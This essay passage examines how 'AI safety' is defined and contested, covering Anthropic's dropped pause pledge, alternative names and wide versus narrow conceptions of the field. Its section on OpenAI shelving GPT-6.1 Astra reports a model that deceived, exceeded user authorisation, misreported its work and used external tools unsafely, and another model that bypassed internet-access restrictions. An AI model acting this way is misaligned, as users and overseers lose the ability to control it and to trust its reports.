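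This argument holds only if rivals are unwilling to pause, which seems likely, and if Anthropic's staying at the front does more to raise standards than to speed up the race, which is much harder to show. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Competition was also not new in 2026, and the pledge was worth making in 2023 only because stopping might one day be against the company's interests.

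The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

A company can break a promise without safety-washing. Anthropic announced the change, so the policy misled nobody about a pause from that day on. The 29 months before that are harder to judge. During that time the pledge helped the company look responsible, although the company could rewrite it at will. Anthropic was safety-washing if it always expected to drop the pledge once it became burdensome, but not if it sincerely meant to keep it and only later found it too burdensome. The change of policy isn't enough to tell which. In either case, anyone who had treated a voluntary pledge as a guarantee was overrating the evidence.

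The equivocation argument doesn't fit, because the policy was about catastrophic risk from the start and the company didn't offer content filters as a substitute. The opposite charge fits a little better, since a voluntary promise about future dangers can make a law seem unnecessary. But GovAI says that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The promise may have done more to bring about binding rules than to prevent them, at least for catastrophic risks.

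### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests found that the model didn't meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

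Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision as a trade-off. Developers don't want a model to give up when a task gets hard, which they call laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect. But a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

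Just before its annual developer conference, OpenAI dropped a planned release of a model meant for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex because of tests on whether the model stayed within its limits and reported honestly. Those tests bear far more on the risk of a system escaping than on the risk of a chatbot swearing, so OpenAI wasn't using content rules to claim credit for safety. The decision is hard to explain if companies use safety only as a slogan.

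The decision is weaker evidence about motive. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back too. OpenAI was also under pressure because it had disclosed a few days earlier that another model had bypassed restrictions on internet access during training. It had stopped training and tool use for its most capable models while it added precautions. Cancelling the release then might have helped its reputation as well as its users.

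Outsiders can't settle the matter from what OpenAI has told the press. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, Mint could cite simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found the model more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and announced the result. The public knows that the model failed to meet that standard, but not by how much, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar faults.

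## New names for the narrow meaning, from "existential safety" to "notkilleveryoneism"

Some people who use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe have given up on the phrase and looked for another, partly out of concern for honesty. A contributor to *Don't Call It AI Alignment* argued that if developers call an AI "safe" because it won't cause extinction, but it kills people every day, the public will rightly feel misled.

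Four tests help in judging a new name. It should be specific enough to cover an AI system that escapes human control but not a chatbot that swears. A stranger should understand it without an explanation. It should be hard for other people to repurpose. It should look normal in a formal document, such as a law or a grant application. "AI safety" easily passes the second and fourth tests, which helps explain why so many people wanted it.

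### "AGI safety" and "long-term safety"

The simplest way to narrow "AI safety" is to add a qualifier, as Yampolskiy and Fox did in 2013 and MIRI did in 2014 when they wrote about the safety of AGI. Specialists still use the name "AGI safety", but it specifies the kind of system rather than the scale of harm. Read literally, it covers a general-purpose system that swears at a customer but not a narrow program that designs a pathogen capable of killing most of humanity. Critch and Krueger argued in 2020 that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If they are right, "AGI safety" excludes some extinction risks.

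Others distinguished "long-term safety" from "short-term safety". Krueger objected in 2026 that this assumed existential risk was far off, when very capable AI might arrive within a few years. He also complained that "short-term safety" lumped together AI ethics and keeping self-driving cars from crashing, two fields that had almost nothing to do with each other.

### "Alignment"

Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. A MIRI staff member recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the term that year, and Russell wrote about the "value alignment problem" in an essay that November. He later said he had not coined the name. Both accounts could be true, since Shapiro and Shachter had published a little-cited paper on value alignment in 2002.

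The new name spread slowly. Paul Christiano, one of the six who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", called his blog "AI Control", after Bostrom's term "the control problem". He didn't feel strongly about terminology, and sometime between 2016 and 2018 he changed to "alignment" after an email discussion among about a dozen people who often used the word. A newsletter and an online forum with "alignment" in their names followed in 2018. Krueger reported in his 2021 thesis that the word had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk. Supporters of the new name wanted to separate that work from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include.

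But they never agreed on what the new word covered. Suppose somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI hands over some resources, and the AI gives in, although its owners would on reflection call this a mistake. Christiano didn't count this as a failure of alignment, because the AI was trying to do what its owners wanted, but another researcher in the same discussion did. MIRI used the word broadly enough to include the question of how fast an AI might gain new abilities.

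*“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* describes a different ambiguity and proposes two words to resolve it. "Aimability" means making an AI do what its developer or user intends, whether or not that is good. "Goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The bank's loan model that approves anyone with a predicted default risk below 5% is aimable, while whether the 5% rule is just is a question of goalcraft. The distinction is useful, but the new words don't seem to have caught on. Krueger was still trying to clear up much the same confusion in 2026, and he used neither word.

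"Alignment" also confuses people who hear it for the first time. A commenter on *AI #11*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, said that the term's supporters had picked it partly because it sounded good, and that in ordinary English it suggests an alternative to control. He wrote that if they defined a dog as a pet that either barks or meows, they should expect people to be confused.

### How language models changed "alignment"

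In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger dates the biggest change in the meaning of "alignment" to GPT-3. The model only predicted the next word of a text, so it didn't follow instructions. To translate "apple" into French, a user had to write a list such as "Strawberry -> Fraise, Orange -> Orange, Apple ->", which the model would continue with "Pomme". Developers then used techniques from alignment research to train such models to respond to plain requests, which made them into products. Researchers who had dismissed alignment as nonsense now needed it, and many began to use the word for getting language models to do what people want.

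The original alignment problem was getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. In that sense, a model that mistranslates "apple" is misaligned if it knows the French word and deliberately gives another, but not if it never learned the word. Under the newer usage, both are alignment failures. Ren and colleagues followed the newer usage in 2024 when they tested alignment partly by whether people preferred a model's replies.

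Krueger thinks this looseness makes the situation seem better than it is. He argues that when a company calls a model "aligned", it means only that the model seems aligned to the people who built it, because nobody can yet verify a model's goals. A translation app waits for instructions, so its good behaviour is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave if people trusted it to run things unsupervised. And an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted might serve a company that cared about profit and not about people. Krueger offers no evidence that any particular person was misled, but his points about verification don't depend on it.

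In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a post published in or before October 2022, a researcher who preferred the term "alignment" wrote that it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need a new word soon. On a semantic treadmill, each replacement word gradually picks up the problems of the word it replaced.

Krueger recalls a more recent conversation in which a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. One conversation is thin evidence, but this researcher used "alignment" for respectable everyday work and "safety" for the worry about catastrophe, the narrow meaning that others thought the word had lost. Krueger says people now often use "AI safety" once again as shorthand for preventing existential risk, although the phrase still covers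 much else.

### "Existential safety" and "x-safety"

"Existential safety" was in use by June 2020, when Critch and Krueger put it in the title of a long report on research directions. They wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought one cause was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems.

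Critch and Krueger still considered the smaller problems relevant. They thought a solution to the pedestrian case might help with existential safety if it still worked on more powerful systems, but could create a false sense of security if it failed on them. They noted that people often don't class fairness and accountability as safety problems, because many of these problems pose no direct physical danger. But if AI came to have a large effect on the whole world, an unfairly governed system could threaten everyone, much as a badly governed state can threaten public safety.

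They focused on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that humanity's survival matters. This made "existential safety" narrower than Bostrom's "existential risk", which also includes a permanent collapse with survivors, so the name had two possible meanings from the start. Three years later, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) still explained that by the term he meant reducing the risk of human extinction.

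The name "existential safety" separated two groups that "AI safety" had merged, as Yarin Gal's choice of label showed. Its weakness is that people also use "existential" for other kinds of threats. Participants at the Bletchley Park summit called frontier AI an existential threat to democracy, and business commentators use "existential threat" for anything that might bankrupt a company.

Krueger also uses "x-safety", which appears in his 2021 thesis. The term is short and precise, but readers who don't already know that "x-risk" means existential risk would need it explained.

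### "Notkilleveryoneism"

People usually credit Yudkowsky with coining "notkilleveryoneism". He may have done so, perhaps in a social media post, but the earliest use that can be firmly dated is by Mowshowitz. His *AI #1*, written no earlier than 19 February 2023, uses "dontkilleveryoneism", "Don't-Kill-Everyoneism" and "Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism", and his *AI #3* uses "NotKillEveryoneism". The changing spelling suggests that the word was new or had not yet settled, but it doesn't show that he invented it. He used it in his introduction without explaining it, although he was writing for newcomers, so he may have seen it elsewhere or thought its meaning was obvious.

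Claims about the origins of this community's terms need checking. People also associate Yudkowsky with "FOOM", a word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. A commenter on *Anti-FOOM* found an account of its origin that GPT-4 had made up. The earliest use he could find was in a November 2008 post by the economist Robin Hanson.

Mowshowitz was writing about Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened its users. He complained that when people said "AI safety", they usually meant making sure that an AI didn't say anything racist. He called racism and inequality in AI a "very real" problem, but said it was "hijacking" the term. Sydney's threats were a safety failure in the product sense, but in his sense they were closer to a useful warning, because he saw no short-term danger that Sydney would destroy humanity and hoped it would frighten people into taking later systems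 seriously.

The word soon spread. On 21 March a writer on MIRI's blog described a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". In a magazine article that spring, Yudkowsky wrote that by safety he meant "not killing literally everyone". On 10 May a blogger published a short personal post called *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, welcoming the fact that people could now talk openly about the danger. But these writers all belonged to the same small community, and the one on MIRI's blog still added the established word, "alignment", in brackets.

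### Would everyone die?

The blogger nostalgebraist, whom *Response to nostalgebraist* quotes at length, objected that the name "notkilleveryoneism" gives its users an unfair advantage in the argument, since nobody would want to be "a not-notkilleveryoneist". He also thought that its users don't mean what ordinary people would take them to mean. Everyone alive today will die eventually, with or without AI, and he thought they were really worried about who would control the distant future.

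There is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz defined his term as the desire that AI should not kill all people and should not "wipe out all value in the universe", and the second half goes well beyond murder. The May blog post ended by saying that it still felt weird to talk about stakes higher than killing all humans. *Response to nostalgebraist* replies that people can have two reasons for wanting to solve a problem and mention the more intuitive one first. Most people don't want an AI to murder them or their children, whatever they think about the next million years. This is a good defence of using the word to persuade the public, but it concedes that the word leaves out part of the motive.

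Someone who also fears AI takeover raised another objection in a comment on the reply. He put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone below 50%, although he saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. He thought the AI might be slightly kind, as humans might be towards aliens, or might have something to gain by bargaining. If somebody puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30% and thinks that 40% of takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of everyone dying is 12%. The word "notkilleveryoneism" doesn't cover the other 18%, in which some people survive under the control of machines.

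Read literally, "notkilleveryoneism" is even narrower than Yudkowsky's definition of a safe AGI, which would rule out a machine certain to kill two billion people even if it did not kill everyone.

The critic compared the term to calling opposition to Vladimir Putin "not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". Someone might sensibly oppose Putin for fear of a war that killed more than ten million people, but the name would lead listeners to think they expected every American to die. The defender accepted part of this criticism. He changed a sentence about AI killing all humans to refer to the *possibility* of this, and added that he didn't use the word "notkilleveryoneism" himself.

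### "Extinction risk"

The term "extinction risk" was in use before it was applied to AI. Critch and Krueger quote Matheny, who in 2007 discussed extinction risks of every kind and why governments neglect them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety used it for AI in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement.

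Keeping the statement to a single sentence made it easier to sign, because signatories didn't have to agree on how an AI would cause extinction, how likely this was, or what governments should do about it. The Bletchley Declaration also won signatures by leaving things open, including which harms counted as safety problems, whereas the statement named a single harm. In *AI #14*, Mowshowitz presented the statement as a petition warning that AI might kill everyone, so for him the formal phrase and the informal one meant the same thing. The objection about survivors therefore applies to both.

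The blunter wording has since reached a large audience without any special term. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Although he works on alignment, he used the phrase "kill all humans" when addressing the public. This doesn't prove that plain words work better than coined ones, since a second Fortune (2026) article attributed the difference from earlier warnings partly to the support of Coxon's former colleagues.

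### The price of an awkward word

| Name | Specific? | Clear to a stranger? | Hard to take over? | Fit for a formal document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety | About the machine, not the harm | Partly | No | Yes |
| Alignment | Less than it was | No | No | Yes |
| Existential safety | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| x-safety | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Notkilleveryoneism | Yes, more than some users intend | Yes, though it sounds like a joke | Yes | No |
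| Extinction risk | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

"Notkilleveryoneism" is likely to keep its narrow meaning because people who mean something else by "safety" have little reason to use it. A company can advertise "our safest model yet", but "our most notkilleveryoneist model yet" would make customers wonder whether the previous model was dangerous. Researchers who stop chatbots from swearing would sound absurd if they called their work notkilleveryoneism, and a minister could hardly open an institute with that name.

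The same awkwardness puts off people who share the fear. A professor worried about extinction can't easily use the word in a grant application, and a legislator can't put it in a bill. A joke about everyone dying may also make listeners think the speaker isn't serious, or that the subject belongs to an online clique.

*Anti-FOOM* argues against cute insider names in general. Its readers replied that odd names can spread, citing "Brexit" and "YIMBY" (yes in my back yard, the slogan of people who want more housing). One of them added "woke", which he thought activists had used very successfully to build a coalition against what it stood for. But "woke" reached millions of people largely because its opponents took it over, and the inventors of a new name for AI safety would want to avoid that.

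"Extinction risk" does best on the four tests because people already use "extinction" for dinosaurs and pandas, which keeps its meaning steady. Stretching it to cover a rude chatbot would sound ridiculous. Opponents can still say that the risk is tiny without disputing what the word means. However, the phrase names a danger rather than a field of work, and it leaves out futures in which people survive without any control over their lives. Including those futures requires a looser word such as "existential" or "catastrophic". A law can fix the meaning of a loose word, as California did with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but only within that law.

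The word "alignment" changed most when the work it named became useful, which suggests that success makes it harder to keep a name's meaning narrow. Any name for a field that attracts money and talent will also attract people with other purposes. One reader of Krueger's posts would go back to "friendliness". He argued that no human is "safe" from an ant's point of view, because the difference in power is too great, and that an ant should hope only for humans who are friendly to ants. This describes well what people would need from a superintelligent machine, but a stranger who heard of "friendly AI" today would probably think of a polite chatbot.

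## Should the term be wide or narrow?

Most disputes about "AI safety" concern what the phrase means or used to mean, but the philosophers Jacqueline Harding, of Stanford, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University–Newark, asked what it should mean. They used conceptual engineering, which involves deciding what a concept is for, comparing candidate concepts and recommending the one that best serves that purpose. They recommend a wide concept.

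They think the choice matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, which projects get money and which experts politicians consult. Companies' rules give this some support. In documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, AI developers say which dangerous model abilities would oblige them to take precautions. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these documents have no such trigger for racial discrimination. The exceptions they found were NVIDIA's framework, which covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Other developers could reply that discrimination law already applies, though in lending it mainly binds the bank that uses the model.

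### Three conceptions and two purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes a project insofar as it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

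"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" suggests that many researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked but work by a narrower one. For example, a lecturer might tell her students that AI safety means preventing harm from AI and then assign no reading on biased lending.

Research on any of the seven test cases would count as AI safety under the Safety Conception, as long as the swearing and the misplaced advertisement are harms. Using AI to invent better ways of representing voters falls outside the conception, because the aim is to do good rather than prevent harm. So does much research on who may legitimately hold power, and on justice for people whom a system has already hurt. A project to stop a loan model from discriminating would be AI safety, but a project on whether banks should have so much say over people's lives might not be. The conception would therefore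 cover only part of what concerned Lazar and Nelson, who worried about power as well as injury.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the three conceptions by how well they explain what makes the research people already recognise as AI safety a single field, and by how well they help to reduce the harm that AI does. In their account, a concept affects harm indirectly, through decisions about grants and whom to consult.

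### Is it one field?

Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power. Some engineers build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike those a system was designed for. Both kinds of work are generally counted as AI safety, though they share no method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute this to their shared aim of preventing harm from AI. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception can't explain why anomaly detection belongs, because most technical research uses existing models and would help against small harms as well as large ones. The Engineering Conception can't explain why the philosophical work belongs. Any conception wider than theirs would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and nothing would connect these to the rest.

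Whether a wide or narrow definition fits better depends on which projects one starts from. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports on a review in which very few safety papers dealt with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. A definition that excluded most of those papers would be odd. But someone who started from MIRI's work and the forums where people discuss extinction would find that the Catastrophic Conception fits very well. They could treat anomaly detection as a tool the field borrows, just as astronomers use statistics without calling it a branch of astronomy.

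Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that small and large harms often have the same cause. Chatbots produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they learned from text containing such things. This is largely true, but a shared cause doesn't settle whether one term should cover both. Cigarettes cause lung cancer and house fires, yet oncology and firefighting are separate professions. For dividing up work, it matters more whether one remedy deals with both harms. Deleting every insult and bomb recipe from the training text would probably make a chatbot politer, but a capable model might still work out the recipe from chemistry textbooks. The escaped system is dangerous because of its goals, which such filtering might not affect.

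*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes a different link, in which harm from present AI makes other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods kept governments from cooperating during a pandemic, somebody worried about extinction would have reason to study them. The paper calls this a first step and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research. The argument gives the two groups a good reason to read each other's work, but it brings in only harms that raise the chance of a catastrophe, which excludes the rude chatbot and perhaps a single bank's loan model. Someone could accept the whole argument and still hold the Catastrophic Conception.

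### Would a wide field prevent more harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini test the practical purpose by imagining three research communities. The wide community ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are likely to prevent, and politicians consult its members based on what they know about preventing that harm. The catastrophe community ranks projects only by how much they would help against future catastrophes, and the engineering community considers only projects that use engineering methods. Both narrower communities automatically pass over some good projects, so the wide community should prevent more harm.

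They add that a narrow field rewards people for describing their work in the right way. If two researchers ran the same experiment on a current chatbot, only the one who claimed that the result would carry over to future systems would be doing AI safety. The Safety Conception has a milder version of this problem, because it admits projects that *aim* to prevent harm. If two people make the same improvement to a chatbot, and one says it was to protect users while the other says it was to increase sales, only the first is in the field. A company that wanted to safety-wash its work could easily pass this test.

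Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority under a wide definition. If it prevents more harm than the alternatives, they say, the wide community will fund it anyway. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case they think it shouldn't come first.

To test this reply, suppose a field has $40 million and each project costs $10 million. The table shows how many lives each project would save on average. A project on catastrophe would save 1,000 if, for example, it reduced the chance of all eight billion people dying by one in eight million.

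| Rank within its kind | Work on catastrophe | Work on present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1,000 | 600 |
| Second | 500 | 400 |
| Third | 200 | 150 |
| Fourth | 100 | 50 |

A narrow field would fund the four projects on catastrophe and save 1,800 lives. A wide field that chose the best projects of either kind would fund the ones that save 1,000, 600, 500 and 400 lives, for a total of 2,500.

Now suppose the wide field's grants committee prefers projects that can show results within a year. Nobody can show that a project prevented a catastrophe, so the committee chooses the four projects on present harm and saves 1,200 lives. The wide field now does worse than the narrow one, although it has the same money and projects to choose from.

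A wide field could also do worse with a perfect committee. If half of the money came from donors who feared extinction and stopped giving when the field widened, the remaining $20 million would fund the best project of each kind and save 1,600 lives, fewer than 1,800.

With the same money and perfect judgement, a wide field can't do worse than a narrow one, because it can always pick the narrow field's projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion therefore follows almost automatically from their description of a wide community that chooses projects purely on merit. Their comparison also leaves out what happens to the projects a narrow field rejects. If a separate field called AI ethics had half of the $40 million, each field could fund its own two best projects, and together they would save 2,500 lives, as many as the wide field. A narrow term does little damage if another field has the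 money and expertise for the projects it excludes.

### Ranking by merit

Experts don't agree on a ranking that a wide field could follow. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (on 26.8% of lists), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have put each risk on about 12.5% of lists. The order also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these worries but twentieth when people with relevant expertise rated severity.

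Lives saved is also a poor measure for the loan model. To compare it with the escaped system, a committee would have to decide how many unfair refusals are as bad as one death. People disagree about that on moral grounds, so more data won't settle it.

When nobody can agree on which research has merit, convenience has more influence. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. They used a narrow definition of safety, yet found very few papers on the catastrophic dangers at its centre. Britain's institute, which had a very wide definition, also moved towards the tests it was best placed to run. The choice of definition seems to have little effect on what researchers do.

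### Competition for money and attention

People who study bias say that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and some who fear extinction say that widening the term "safety" distracts from extinction. Both groups assume that attention to one topic takes attention away from the other.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the complaint about talk of extinction as a formal argument. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harm today. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that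 talk of extinction had caused this, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They added that more investment could pay for work on both extinction and present harm. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, but readers can check the reasoning. The same reasoning applies to the complaint about widening the term, which also needs evidence of cause.

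The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on news headlines contain one hint that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate risks. In their second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop. But a field's name would be most likely to affect funding and regulators' attention, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such findings do not settle the effects on either.

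### The case for separate names

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stretching a definition is generally a mistake, since "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". This argument for separate names doesn't depend on which problem is more important. A bank can correct its loan model next month, but people might never get the chance to correct an AI system that escaped. Someone who calls both problems "AI safety" may, for example, wait for a problem to appear before fixing it, a habit that suits only the loan model. Researchers can probably keep the two apart whatever they call them, but a legislator who reads one briefing a year on AI safety may not.

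Anthony Aguirre's advice to name the particular problem suits conversations better than institutions. His two examples were deepfakes and openly released models. An institute set up in 2024 to study only those would have had no mandate to study the unreleased OpenAI model that accessed external systems during testing in 2026. A general word leaves room for problems that nobody has thought of yet. Aguirre also guessed that "safety" might have reached its widest coverage and that people would start using other adjectives. Less than a year later, the British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name.

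Albergotti's own argument was about organisations. He asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, ensure every product is safe and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could do all that, he wrote, so one term probably shouldn't cover all of AI's effects either. In his view, the people who keep criminals from making bioweapons shouldn't also have to check the ethnic diversity of generated pictures.

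Albergotti is right about the staff, but his conclusion about the term doesn't follow. "Public health" covers vaccines, sewers and smoking, even though different specialists work on each. American agencies also use "safety" for different jobs, and the other words in their names show what each one looks after, as in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. His comparison therefore supports adding qualifiers to "safety" at least as well as it supports narrowing its meaning.

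Cars provide a better argument for a narrow term, because they show that leaving a harm out of the name need not mean neglecting it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, gives the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety as an example of how hard it is to set the limits of AI safety. Exhaust fumes kill people, so by the Safety Conception's logic, research on them would count as car safety research. Most people mean crashes when they talk about car safety, but governments regulate exhaust anyway.

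### Who blurred the meanings?

Some people who fear extinction from AI blame their own side for the confusion. In an online discussion, one critic accused colleagues of deliberately conflating different harms to win support from the political left, which he thought was generally hostile to technology. He said that a Cambridge research centre had treated near-term and long-term harms as the same, that an introductory course on AI safety had listed a dozen left-wing concerns before mentioning a machine takeover, and that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred brand safety with existential safety to gain influence inside the company. He gave no links for these claims. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI as largely about discrimination, but this is a poor example because the order covered discrimination and safety in separate sections.

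Another participant thought that ordinary research habits explained most of it. A researcher who worries about superintelligence can't experiment on one, so she tests a small existing model and explains in the introduction why the question matters in the long run. Psychologists do much the same when they study the mind by testing 20 undergraduates. In AI companies, researchers often hold senior positions, so nobody objects when a "long-term safety" team works mainly on present models.

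The documents show that people who feared extinction used the word broadly, but they don't show why. Krueger's account of a bid for respectability is from memory, and Yudkowsky called his own suspicion of bias researchers a guess. Trust and safety teams had their own reasons for using the word, so several groups could have widened the term without any of them intending that result.

Using a vague term to win allies has a known weakness. Alexis de Tocqueville compared an abstract term to a box with a false bottom, where a person can put in any idea and take it out again unseen. People can agree to support "AI safety" while each has a different danger in mind, and they discover the difference only when somebody has to spend money or write a rule.

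### Has the wide term invited political attack?

Albergotti thought that putting work on bioweapon risks and image diversity under one heading exposed both to toxic political argument and made both less likely to succeed. In 2026 Krueger claimed that this had happened, writing that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thought companies had made this easier by making racial and gender bias major targets of their early safety work on language models.

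Parts of this account are well documented, such as the early worry about "woke AI" and the later renaming of the British and American institutes.

It is much less certain that a narrow term would have escaped the attack. Companies that wanted fewer rules and governments that wanted faster growth had reasons unrelated to bias for opposing safety work. Even "national security," which hardly sounds "woke," drew a charge of censorship from Howard Lutnick. Krueger himself wasn't sure how successful the attack had been, and he didn't think confusion over the term had greatly damaged the discussion.

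A wide agenda also attracts supporters. Nelson told Albergotti that the issues in Harris's speech, such as fraud against older people, all had some support in both American parties. Krueger mentions later studies that found language models biased against conservatives, which gives both parties a reason to care about bias. The political risk seems to come more from particular issues, such as the ethnicity of people in generated pictures, than from the number of issues. Campaigners against human extinction from AI might win more votes by joining forces with people protecting children from chatbots than by insisting on a separate term.

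### Keeping the wide word and qualifying it

Fearnley and Habli suggest a middle course. They would have researchers, practitioners and policymakers state which conception of safety they are using.

Nobody can make people specify what they mean by "AI safety" in conversation, but funders, journals and parliaments could require it in documents that allocate money, impose duties or award grades. A ministry with $50 million for "AI safety" would have to announce, say, $30 million for keeping advanced systems under control and $20 million for detecting discrimination in systems already in use. Researchers on each subject would know what they could apply for, and a committee that preferred quick results could not spend the whole sum on one subject.

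Adjectives alone may not be enough, since the meaning of "existential" has also begun to broaden and headline writers tend to drop qualifiers. A description that names the harm, the victims and the kind of system is harder to broaden. For example, "tests whether chatbots encourage children to harm themselves" leaves little doubt about what an institute does, even if a newspaper calls it the AI safety institute.

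Harding and Kirk-Giannini might object that qualifiers would end up dividing the field. They say their arguments apply to any separate discipline devoted only to existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its name. They want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want both kinds of research in the same conferences and journals. The conferences are already shared to some extent. In Silva and Oduro's count, 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A labelled budget need not separate people who work together, just as a hospital's separate budgets for surgery and radiology don't stop its doctors from discussing a patient.

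A minister who disliked research on bias could quickly cut it if it had its own budget line, whereas under a wide heading the work might survive unnoticed. But it might also disappear from a wide heading without anyone noticing, as bias testing nearly did from the British institute's published results. With a separate line, the researchers who lost their funding could at least show parliament what the minister had cut and when.
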